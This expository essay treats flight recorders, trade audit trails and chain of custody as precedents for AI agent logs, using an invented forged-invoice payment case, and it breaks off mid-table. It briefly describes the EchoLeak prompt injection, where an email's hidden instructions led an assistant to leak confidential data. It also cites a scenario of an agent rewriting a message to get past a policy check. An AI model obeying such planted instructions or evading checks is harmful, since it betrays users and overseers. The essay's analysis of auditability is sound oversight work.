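# Flight recorders, trade audit trails and chain of custody as precedents for AI agent logs

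## Three kinds of record and the question each one answers

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Agents already send messages, delete files and issue payments, and they often hand parts of their tasks to other agents, called subagents. When such a system causes harm, the people who have to explain it may have little evidence except the agent log, the stored record of the agent's inputs and outputs. Developers have begun to compare these logs to the "black box" of an aircraft. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents open-source software as a black-box recorder for agents, on the grounds that ordinary logs are incomplete, can be altered and cannot be used to re-run what an agent did. Two other kinds of record are also relevant: the audit trails that regulators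 use to track securities trades, and the custody records that police and courts keep for evidence.

### A forged invoice

Suppose a finance officer asks an AI agent to pay the company's overdue invoices by the end of the day. The agent divides the work between two subagents. One reads the invoices in a shared mailbox, compares them with the list of suppliers and marks each as payable or not. The other sends payment orders to the bank for the payable ones. One invoice is a forgery with a real supplier's name and a thief's account number. The first subagent marks it as payable, the second pays 48,000 euros, and nobody notices until the real supplier writes three weeks later to ask for its money.

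*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a full log as a record of every input and output of both the AI model and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls. A full log of that run would contain the officer's request, the company's standing instructions to the agent, the messages that assigned the two tasks, the text of the forged invoice as the first subagent received it, the result of the supplier lookup, the payment order and the bank's reply, with timestamps and identifiers linking the entries. It might also contain reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working out what to do, before its answer or action. A trace might show that the first subagent noticed the new account number and treated it as a routine change of bank. Traces are useful but not conclusive because, as Ezell and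 colleagues note, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that led to its action.

How much of an agent's action can be reconstructed from a log depends on what the company chose to store. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. An entry reading "supplier lookup completed" would have the same problem.

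A log alone also does not identify the accountable person, meaning the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and who must answer for the result. That might be the finance officer, the company, or a firm that runs the agent on the company's behalf. The log can supply relevant facts, but contracts, law and the company's own rules determine who is accountable.

### Three questions and three precedents

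People will read the log of the invoice run for different reasons. Whoever maintains the system needs to know what caused the loss, to prevent another. The company's auditors will ask who did or authorised what, and in particular whether a request to pay overdue invoices covered a payment to an account the company had never used. If the supplier sues, its lawyers will ask whether anyone should believe the log, given that the company kept it.

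Nian and colleagues start from a similar case, in which an agent reads customer records and then sends an email that improperly discloses information, but they divide the questions more finely. They say an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The first two matter most for finding a cause, and the next two for assigning responsibility. They treat trustworthiness as the foundation because an auditor can appear to settle the other four questions using a log that someone has secretly edited.

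Flight recorders exist mainly to help investigators work out why a crash happened. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements of an aircraft's state and controls, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Both are built to survive a crash.

Securities regulators needed to see who did what in a market where one order may pass through several firms. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets them reconstruct a sequence of transactions. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links the events in the life of each order for listed shares and options and for over-the-counter shares.

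Chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. It helps a court decide whether to trust the item. For example, a party can use it to help show that the hard drive in the courtroom is the one the police seized, and that nobody has changed its contents since.

The questions and precedents match only loosely, since an investigator reading a flight recorder also needs to know that the data are genuine. But the questions are distinct in practice, and an investigator can know what happened without knowing why. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe the attack but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request or distinguished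 them and complied anyway. Finding out would require the detailed logs and reasoning traces. The cause matters in the invoice case too, because a subagent that overlooked the changed account number needs a different repair from one that noticed the change but had no instruction to stop.

### Genuine, unaltered and still wrong

Whether a record can be believed involves several questions, which a diary can illustrate. Suppose a historian buys a diary that the seller attributes to a ship's doctor. It has authenticity if the doctor did write it, and integrity if nobody has altered it since. A diary with both properties can still be inaccurate. If the doctor wrote up each week from memory on Sunday, dates and names may be wrong on every page. The diary would then lack reliability, the tendency of a recording process to produce accurate records. If the doctor meant to write about every voyage but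 left one out, the diary would also lack completeness, the property of containing every event the record was meant to contain.

Archivists have argued for decades about separating reliability from authenticity. Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, insists that proving a record authentic never makes it more reliable than it was when it was created. An electronic message written without any controlled procedure remains unreliable even after it is sealed and time-stamped. A record is reliable if it has the required elements, such as a date and a signature, and a competent person made it under set rules, soon after the event, with a duty or an interest in getting it right. Duranti complained in the 1990s that the keepers of electronic records were putting their effort into seals while the making of the records had become sloppy.

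The same complaint applies to agent logs. A cryptographic seal on the invoice log could show that nobody inserted the words "supplier verified" after the loss, but not that any verification took place. InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, cites a definition under which trust in computer-generated records rests on the reliability of the software. An agent log mixes the output of two rather different kinds of software. Scaffolding code can record a payment order automatically as it sends it, while the reasoning trace is text from the model, whose conduct is under investigation. A reader therefore has grounds to rely more on the scaffolding's record than on the reasoning trace, even when the same seal covers both.

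Definitions of completeness vary. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* includes it in integrity, which it defines as being "complete and unaltered". *Principles on Full and Accurate Records* (2023), from CAARA, the council of Australasian public archives, instead lists separate requirements. A complete record includes the context needed to understand a transaction, while comprehensive records cover the whole of an organisation's business. Separating completeness from integrity is useful for agent logs because software may never have recorded an event, and no check for later alteration will reveal that. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only a database query and the final email, each entry is true, but an auditor cannot tell whether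 the agent was doing an ordinary task or trying to get round the policy. They concede that their measure of coverage does not distinguish a step that never occurred from one that went unrecorded.

A log can be complete by its designers' standard and still be useless for the question at hand. Let π be a machine-checkable rule, such as "no payment to a new account without human approval", and let L be the log. *Auditable Agents* gives three possible results for checking π against L: comply, violate, or ⊥, meaning that the log cannot decide. If π depends on a field that every relevant entry lacks, then π(L) = ⊥, however many entries L contains. Nian and colleagues fairly call this "not a deep result", but in practice it means that whoever designs the log format decides in advance which later questions the log can answer.

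### Many hands, and no view of the whole

Most of these problems would arise with a single agent using a single tool, but delegation makes them worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing the work. It warns that in long chains, where agent A instructs B and B instructs C, each agent carries out any request that doesn't trigger one of its safety rules, so a small misunderstanding, or a harm visible only in context, can pass down the chain unchallenged. In the invoice case, the second subagent received an item marked payable, and nothing in its task required it to check the invoice again.

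*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the resulting split. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, has nominal authority but limited sight of its subagents' reasoning, while each subagent controls its own actions without knowing the wider context. Someone who read only the second subagent's log would find a correctly executed payment on a valid instruction. To see the fraud, a reader needs the entries from all three agents and a way to link them. Investigators of an office fraud can also interview the clerks, but a subagent may stop running after a few minutes, and a new copy of the model has no memory of the payment.

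Political theorists call a human version of this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it becomes hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that it can still be possible to identify them. On the standard view that Thompson adapts, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if the person was negligent in not knowing. An executive can therefore be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

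A good log helps with both parts of that test, because it can show which steps led to the payment and what information the finance officer had at the time. It helps less with people whose decisions came earlier. Thompson argues that when individual errors look trivial beside the harm, attention should move to whoever designed the faulty process or had the power to change it and did not. In the invoice case, that may be a manager who decided months earlier to let the agent pay new accounts without a second check. The log of the run will contain the finance officer's name but probably nothing about the manager's decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for what can follow, when the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

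### What an argument from precedent must show

In common-law courts, a precedent is an earlier decision that later courts have to follow when the facts are the same in all relevant respects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains. Flight recorders and audit trails are precedents only in a looser sense, since the rules for aircraft do not oblige anyone to build agent logs in a particular way. They support an argument from analogy instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of such an argument: S resembles T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, and therefore T has Q or something like it. In the black-box comparison, S is flight recorders, T is agent logs, and Q is "allows investigators to find the cause of a disaster".

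The conclusion of such an argument never follows with certainty, and counting resemblances does little to strengthen the argument. A line of British cases shows why. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a dead snail in it. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the outcome depended on whether the injured person had a chance to inspect the thing beforehand.

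The philosopher Mary Hesse set conditions for this kind of judgement, two of which suit this problem. The features that S and T share must be causally connected with Q, and T must not be known to lack anything essential to the way S produces Q. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is too strict as a general rule because it would exclude analogies in mathematics, but it seems about right for deciding whether a method of record-keeping will work in a new setting. Anyone arguing from one of the three precedents therefore has to identify the features that made the old record work, and then show that agent logs have them or could acquire them.

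*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies this sort of test to the flight recorder. According to the paper, people can trust the recorder because parties other than the operator build and seal it and control how it is opened and read. A log from the operator's own software is closer to a logbook that the crew writes up themselves. Even if the log is careful, honest and tamper-evident, meaning that a later alteration would show, its credibility still rests on the operator. If the paper is right, a seal alone does not justify calling an agent log a black box. In the invoice case, the company runs the software that writes the log, stores the only copy and decides who may see it.

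## Flight recorders: finding the cause of an accident

Agent logs borrow the name "black box" from flight recorders, which are bright orange so that searchers can spot them. The recorders' current design owes a good deal to accidents in which the evidence investigators needed was never recorded or had been overwritten.

### The Comet crashes and the first recorders

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard, and the crew sent no distress call. The airline withdrew its Comets. With most of the wreckage still on the seabed, the engineers who reviewed the design could only list possible causes, such as an engine fire, and modify the aircraft to guard against each. Comets went back into service in March. About two weeks later another broke up near Naples, and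 21 more people died.

The explanation eventually came from wreckage and a laboratory test. The Royal Navy recovered much of the Elba aircraft from the sea. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights. The cabin wall split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal, a process called fatigue.

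David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, took part in discussions of the Comet losses. He had seen a pocket-sized dictation machine at a trade fair, and reasoned that if one had been running in the cockpit, the crew's last words might hold a clue to the cause. Within a few years he built a prototype that kept the last four hours of speech, along with instrument readings, on a steel wire.

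The United States twice ordered airlines to carry simple flight recorders in the 1940s and twice withdrew the order because nobody could supply a reliable one. From 1958 it required large airliners that flew at high altitude to carry a recorder that scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time onto metal foil. Australia became the first country to require voice recorders after an inquiry failed to explain why an airliner had crashed into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, in 1960.

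Before recorders, investigators had wreckage, witnesses and the crew's radio messages. Wreckage can show what broke, but it reveals much less about the order of events or what the pilots knew. In the Comet case, a recorder would probably have shown a normal climb and then nothing. That might have persuaded the engineers to look for a sudden structural failure before the aircraft flew again, but it would not have solved the case, because investigators would still have had to find the crack.

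### What the two recorders capture

The flight data recorder depends on sensors throughout the aircraft. An acquisition unit samples each sensor's signal at a fixed rate, converts it to a number and puts that number in a set position in a repeating frame. The recorder stores the stream of frames. Investigators cannot interpret the data without a document that lists which position holds which measurement and how to convert each number into units such as knots or degrees.

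US rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record at least 88 parameters, including the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude, the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces and the thrust of each engine. Many modern aircraft record more than a thousand. Recording both the control inputs and the surface positions lets an investigator tell whether the pilot never pulled back, or did but the elevator failed to move.

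The sampling rate limits how precisely investigators can time an event. If the recording system samples a switch every Δ seconds and first finds it in a new position at time t, the switch moved at some point between t − Δ and t. If two switches first appear in their new positions d seconds apart, the real interval lies between d − Δ and d + Δ. With one sample per second, an apparent gap of one second could really be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds.

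The cockpit voice recorder usually has four channels, which take sound from the crew's headsets and from a microphone in the cockpit ceiling. Investigators listen to the background sounds as well as the conversation and radio calls. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recently lengthened these recordings, and its rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), mentions engine noise, stall warnings, the movement of the landing gear, and "other clicks and pops". Investigators can use such sounds to work out engine speed and the time of some system failures. For example, a propeller with B blades turning at n revolutions per minute produces a tone of B × n / 60 cycles per second, so a four-bladed propeller that produces a tone of 80 cycles per second is turning at 1,200 revolutions per minute.

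The voice recording is also the main source on what the crew noticed, intended and misunderstood. Its nearest counterpart in an agent log is the reasoning trace. But pilots talk to each other in order to fly the aircraft, and they leave a great deal unsaid, so a pilot who never mentions a warning light may still have seen it.

### Surviving the crash and being found

Only the memory needs to survive an accident, so manufacturers put it in a small armoured and insulated capsule. Aircraft builders usually mount the recorder in the tail, which tends to be damaged least in a nose-first impact. Under the current international specification, the capsule must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, a fire at 1,100 °C for an hour, a temperature of 260 °C for ten hours, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. It must also pass tests for crushing and for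 the impact of a steel spike.

A beacon attached to the recorder emits ultrasonic pulses once it gets wet. These beacons used to run for 30 days. After Air France 447 fell into the Atlantic in June 2009, the pulses stopped long before anyone located the wreck, and search teams recovered the recorders only in May 2011, from a depth of about 3,900 metres. The recordings were still readable. Regulators later required beacons that run for 90 days. Searchers have never found the recorders of Malaysia Airlines 370, which disappeared in 2014.

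### Putting several recordings on one clock

The data recorder, the voice recorder, the radar and the control tower's audio system may all keep slightly different time, and older voice tapes also ran fast or slow. Investigators have to convert these recordings to a common clock to tell whether a pilot called out before or after an engine lost power.

Radio calls make this possible. When a pilot presses the button to transmit, the data recorder stores the change in the button's state, the voice recorder stores the words, and the tower's system stores the same words with its own time. Let v be the time elapsed on the voice recording and f the time on the data recorder. Investigators look for values of a and b that satisfy

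f = a + b × v

for every call that appears on both. Suppose two calls begin at 600 and 1,800 seconds on the voice recording, and the data recorder shows the button going down at 4,210 and 5,410 seconds. The difference is 3,610 seconds both times, so the clocks run at the same rate (b = 1) and the offset a is 3,610. A click at 1,750 seconds on the voice recording then belongs at 5,360 seconds in the flight data, where an investigator can check whether any switch moved. Further calls, and alarms that leave a mark on both recordings, serve as a check on the fit.

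The tower audio ties the timeline to clock time, and radar adds the aircraft's position, though a typical airport radar updates only about every five seconds. Even a well-aligned timeline can mislead if someone gets the time standard wrong. FLYING's *Air India Crash Investigation Focuses on Fuel Switches* gives 08:07:33 "local time" for the aircraft's take-off clearance at Ahmedabad, India, but that figure is in Coordinated Universal Time. The local time was 13:37:33.

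### Overwriting and the 25-hour rule

Both recorders run in a loop, so new data replace the oldest when the memory is full. The retention period (the time before a record is deleted or overwritten) has long been 25 hours for flight data in the United States. Voice recorders originally kept 30 minutes of audio and later two hours.

Two hours of recording is normally enough after a crash, because the crash cuts the power and stops the recorder. It may not be enough after an accident or near miss that leaves the aircraft in working order. The FAA explains that a voice recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until it powers down or somebody deactivates the recorder. An aircraft that nearly hits another and then lands safely is still recording at the gate and on the next flight.

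In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada Airbus A320 had clearance to land on a runway at San Francisco but lined up with the taxiway beside it, where other airliners were waiting to take off. The Airbus came down to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before it began to climb away. By the time Air Canada's managers understood how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the sound from the approach.

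The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, still had the flight data, radar, tower audio, airport video and interviews with the pilots. It concluded that the crew had mistaken the taxiway for the runway, partly because they had not taken in that the parallel runway was closed and dark. But according to the FAA, the investigation had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions, coordinated or perceived their surroundings. The recording could also have contained signs of fatigue. The pilots could describe only what they remembered, and they were interviewed after learning how close they had come to a disaster.

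In October 2018 the NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft. Its supporting report listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the relevant sound. In January 2024 the NTSB told the Department of Transportation of at least 14 more since 2018. That month a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 above Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the recorder's power in time, so it overwrote the cockpit sound of that event too.

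Europe and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, had already adopted a 25-hour requirement for large commercial aircraft built since January 2021. In the United States, Congress ordered the change in 2024, and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026 over the privacy objections of pilots' unions. The rule applies to new airliners built since May 2025 and extends to smaller new aircraft in 2027 and 2029.

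The extra memory is cheap. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a comparable two-hour one, or about $6.6 million a year for all the new aircraft affected. Replacing recorders in existing aircraft costs more because the owner has to buy a whole new unit. The FAA estimated the equipment cost at about $582 million, for 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each, and left such a requirement out of its rule. The NTSB disputed the number of aircraft. It counted about 13,500, which would cost about $338 million at the same price. The dispute now matters little for airliners, because Congress had imposed the requirement on them directly. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice to operators, gives the deadline as 16 May 2030 and confirms that the requirement needs no further rule.

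The estimate of benefits is much weaker than the estimate of costs. The FAA says more audio "may lead to" better recommendations and so to fewer accidents. It left investigators' possible time savings out of its analysis because the effect was too uncertain. It also justifies the rule by calling voice and data recorders the only means of accounting for aircraft movement and crew actions that are critical to finding a probable cause. The San Francisco case suggests that this claim is too strong, because investigators found a cause without the voice recording, though with less detail about the people involved.

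The retention period should depend on how long people take to notice that they need the record. Twenty-five hours of powered time will usually cover a day's flying and leave time for a crew to report an incident and a manager to read the report. In the forged invoice example, the company took three weeks to discover the loss.

### Jeju Air 2216 and the missing four minutes

Longer memory does not help if the recorder stops. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment that had a concrete structure supporting a navigation antenna. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people aboard, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026).

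South Korea's accident investigation board published a preliminary report within a month. Both recorders had stopped at 08:58:50, while the aircraft was about 500 feet up on its approach. Six seconds later the crew declared an emergency and reported a bird strike. That call survives because the tower recorded it. The aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57. The recorders therefore have nothing from the last four minutes and seven seconds, when the crew made the decisions that most need explaining. They abandoned the first approach, turned back and landed in the opposite direction with the wheels up.

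The gap most likely occurred because the aircraft lost electrical power after birds damaged both engines. The FAA describes newer recorders with a built-in battery that keeps them recording to the end of the flight even if the aircraft's electrical system fails. The United States has required backup power for voice recorders on newly built airliners since 2010, and the Jeju aircraft was built in 2009. An armoured capsule protected the memory as intended, but the crash-protection standard covers only data already stored, so it could not have prevented the gap.

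Investigators had to work from other evidence, including video of the landing and the feathers and blood of Baikal teal, a migratory duck, found in both engines. In July 2025, Reuters reported, they prepared to announce that the crew had shut down the left engine although the right one was more damaged. Their evidence included the voice recording, computer data and an engine switch from the wreckage. The board withheld the statement after bereaved families and pilots objected that it blamed the crew before the investigation had finished.

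Meanwhile, the police sent their first cases to prosecutors in late August 2026, 604 days after the crash. According to *600일 기다렸는데… 무안참사 첫 송치는 허위 보도자료 작성 국토부 공무원* (안, 2026), a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, the seven suspects were transport ministry officials accused of putting false information in press releases about the crash. The police had not yet referred anyone to prosecutors over the cause of the crash. Flight recorders could contribute little to a case about press releases, or to one about the embankment, because it was designed and approved years before the flight.

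### Air India 171 and the fuel switches

In the Air India case the recorders ran until the end, but the central question is still open. On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 crashed about half a minute after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people in the aircraft and on the ground. One passenger survived. The aircraft carried two recorders, each storing both data and sound. Fire and impact had damaged the rear one too badly for a normal download, but the front one yielded more than 49 hours of flight data and two hours of cockpit audio, according to FLYING.

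India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) issued a preliminary report a month later. According to Michigan Public's (2025) summary, the aircraft was properly configured and lifted off normally. Three seconds later, at 180 knots, the two switches that control the fuel supply to the engines went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Both engines lost power. About ten seconds after the first movement, one switch went back to "run", and the other followed four seconds later. The engines had begun to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. One of the pilots sent a distress call, and the recording ended six seconds later.

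On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The AAIB reported this exchange only in indirect speech, without identifying the speakers or giving a time. Aviation News Online's *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds* puts the question in quotation marks, as "Why did he cut off?", but that wording comes from the investigators' paraphrase, since a pilot would hardly call the colleague he was speaking to "he". People outside the investigation do not know the actual words, the tone of voice or how soon after the switch movements the pilot spoke.

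Several explanations fit the published facts. A pilot may have moved the switches deliberately, or by mistake while meaning to do something else. An accidental knock is unlikely unless a lock was faulty, because a pilot has to lift each switch over a stop to move it. An electrical fault could also have changed the signal without the switches moving. The exchange between the pilots does not show which of them moved the switches, if either did, because a pilot who had moved them might deny it or might ask the question. Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025) reports that the AAIB drew no conclusion and did not apportion blame. When newspapers attributed the movement to one of the pilots, the head of the NTSB called such reports premature and speculative.

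In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the switches and were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). This finding weakens the theory of a faulty lock. It does not show whether anyone moved the switches, deliberately or by mistake, and on its own it does not rule out an electrical fault elsewhere.

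The AAIB expected to have a draft of its final report in October 2026. On 18 November, the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its last stage. *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (Business Standard, 2026) describes the case, which the captain's father brought to obtain a separate, independent investigation. *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the opposing lawyer pointed out that the final report was still not public.

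### Cause, blame and intention

The AAIB told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that accident investigations serve only to improve safety and prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or settle civil or criminal liability (quoted in The Pioneer, *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready*, 2026). The affidavit relies on the ICAO rules for accident investigations. The bureau's refusal to release the cockpit recordings is based on the same rules.

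The distinction between cause and blame is difficult to maintain after a disaster, even for people who accept it in principle. A safety investigator who finds that a crew mistook a taxiway for a runway will ask how airports light closed runways and how airlines brief crews about closures, since another tired crew might make the same mistake. Somebody deciding on blame has to ask whether these pilots fell below the standard that the law or their employer could expect of them, and whether they had an excuse, as in Thompson's test of responsibility. But the families of the dead often read a statement about cause as a statement about fault, as happened with the Jeju Air announcement. That reading is not unreasonable, because a court will also want to know if a pilot shut down the wrong engine.

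Flight recorders are most useful for establishing the sequence of events and the state of the aircraft. Investigators usually have to infer intention, and two competent authorities can draw opposite inferences from the same recordings. EgyptAir 990 dived into the Atlantic in October 1999 while the relief first officer was alone at the controls. Both recorders survived. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a mechanical failure in the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.

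Sometimes the inference is much stronger. When a Germanwings Airbus flew into the French Alps in March 2015, the flight data showed that somebody had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The voice recorder captured the captain asking to be let back into the cockpit and then trying to break down the door, while the co-pilot could be heard breathing but did not answer. The data also covered the previous flight that morning, when the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. To explain why, they turned to his medical records, which showed a history of severe depression.

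Investigators also check recorders against physical evidence because either source can be wrong or incomplete about the moment that matters. In the Air India wreckage, both thrust levers were close to idle, which might suggest that a pilot had pulled them back. The flight data showed them set for take-off until impact, so the crash must have moved them. On Air France 447, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft stored the speeds shown on the captain's display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. French investigators could reconstruct the aircraft's path in detail but had no direct record of the airspeed that this pilot saw.

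## Trade audit trails: following one order through many firms

A flight recorder covers one aircraft, but an order to buy shares may pass through several brokers and exchanges in less than a second. Each keeps its own records. In May 2010, American regulators had to explain a market collapse from such separate records.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day, and at about 2:40 in the afternoon they began to drop much faster. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty. Shares in some sound companies sold for a cent, and a few others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades because their prices were so far from those of a few minutes earlier.

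The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share and options markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, investigated together. They published their report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. They put much of the blame on a mutual fund company whose computer program sold about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index when few investors wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then passed the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

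Some of those five months went on collecting data from exchanges and brokers and fitting them together, because the SEC had no single record of orders in the share market. Analysis and interviews also took part of that time, and would have taken time with any records. The SEC proposed one audit trail across the share and options markets on 26 May 2010, according to its official timeline, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. This was 20 days after the crash and four months before the regulators could explain it.

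The crash is an imperfect argument for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the database that came out of this proposal. The selling that regulators blamed was in futures, which the CAT does not cover. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash and many other days by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The futures exchange had his order records all along, so a lack of data did not cause the delay in charging him.

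### Blue sheets, OATS and COATS

For several decades, regulators asked brokers about trades using a questionnaire printed on blue paper. As trading grew in the late 1980s, an electronic version replaced it. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes these "electronic blue sheets" as a request-and-response system. Brokers send data only after a regulator suspects something and asks about it. Blue sheets also covered completed trades rather than orders, and in 2010 they did not include the time of a trade. A regulator could use them to find out who had bought a company's shares the day before a takeover, but not to reconstruct the sequence of events during a five-minute collapse.

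Two other systems collected orders continuously, and both began as part of a settlement with the SEC. In 1996 the SEC ordered the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a time-sequenced record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares, which became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS). A settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build a similar record, which became the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS). At the time of the flash crash, OATS did not cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which had its own audit trail. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the brokers' association, extended OATS to all listed shares in 2011.

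Regulators could obtain all of these records and still fail to combine them. According to the SEC, staff first had to translate the records into a common format, which could introduce errors. They then had to find "key fields", items of information that appear in two sources and identify the same event. Some pairs of sources had no key fields in common. Others had fields that were too coarse to tell one event from another, and staff had to match the records by hand.

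Two firms' records can be impossible to match even when every entry is correct, if the entries lack enough detail to tell orders apart. Suppose a broker sends an exchange ten separate orders in the same second, each to buy 100 shares of the same company. Both firms record the company, the number of shares and the time to the nearest second, but each gives the orders its own numbers. The two sets of entries can be paired in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and only one is right. If the ten orders came from ten customers, a regulator cannot tell whose order the exchange executed first. More entries of the same kind would only increase the number of possible pairings. Both firms need to have recorded the same number for each order when the broker sent it to the exchange.

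### What firms report, and by when

The CAT relies on shared numbers of this kind. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers have to report to it when a broker receives or originates an order, when one firm routes the order to another, when the second firm receives it, and when anyone changes, cancels or executes it. A company called FINRA CAT runs the database and links the reports.

Each firm assigns its own number to an order. A firm that routes the order elsewhere also attaches a hand-off number. The sender reports the hand-off number with its own order number, and the receiver does the same with its order number. This repeats at each hand-off until the order reaches an exchange. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach". FINRA CAT's software follows these links and gives every event in the chain the same identifier, the CAT-Order-ID.

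For a trade on a Monday, firms must send their reports by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on Tuesday. FINRA CAT's software checks the reports for missing or impossible values and for hand-off numbers that appear in only one firm's reports. By noon on Tuesday, FINRA CAT must notify firms of errors and make a first try at linking the reports. Firms have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected data, with a final CAT-Order-ID, at 8 a.m. on the following Monday.

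The timetable has loosened. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), an exemption in 2023 let FINRA CAT supply the first, provisional identifiers at 9 p.m. instead of noon on the day after the trade. The amendment, which the SEC approved with some modifications in March 2026, includes a plan to produce provisional identifiers only when the SEC asks for them. Otherwise regulators wait five trading days for linked data. That is still far quicker than in 2010 and probably quick enough for most misconduct investigations. During a crash, though, officials who need to decide by the next morning whether to change the trading rules would have to ask for the provisional identifiers.

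### One order, two brokers and three exchanges

In this invented example, a customer asks a broker called Alder to buy 10,000 shares. Alder sends 4,000 to an exchange called North and passes the other 6,000 to a second broker, Birch, which sends 3,500 to the exchange South and 2,500 to the exchange East. East finds sellers for only 1,000 shares and cancels the rest. The table shows the reports on the buying side.

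| Report | Firm | Event | Shares | Firm's order number | Hand-off number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Receives the customer's order | 10,000 | A17 | |
| 2 | Alder | Routes part to North | 4,000 | A17 | H1 |
| 3 | North | Receives it | 4,000 | N902 | H1 |
| 4 | North | Executes it | 4,000 | N902 | |
| 5 | Alder | Routes the rest to Birch | 6,000 | A17 | H2 |
| 6 | Birch | Receives it | 6,000 | B55 | H2 |
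| 7 | Birch | Routes part to South | 3,500 | B55 | H3 |
| 8 | South | Receives it | 3,500 | S310 | H3 |
| 9 | South | Executes it | 3,500 | S310 | |
| 10 | Birch | Routes the rest to East | 2,500 | B55 | H4 |
| 11 | East | Receives it | 2,500 | E78 | H4 |
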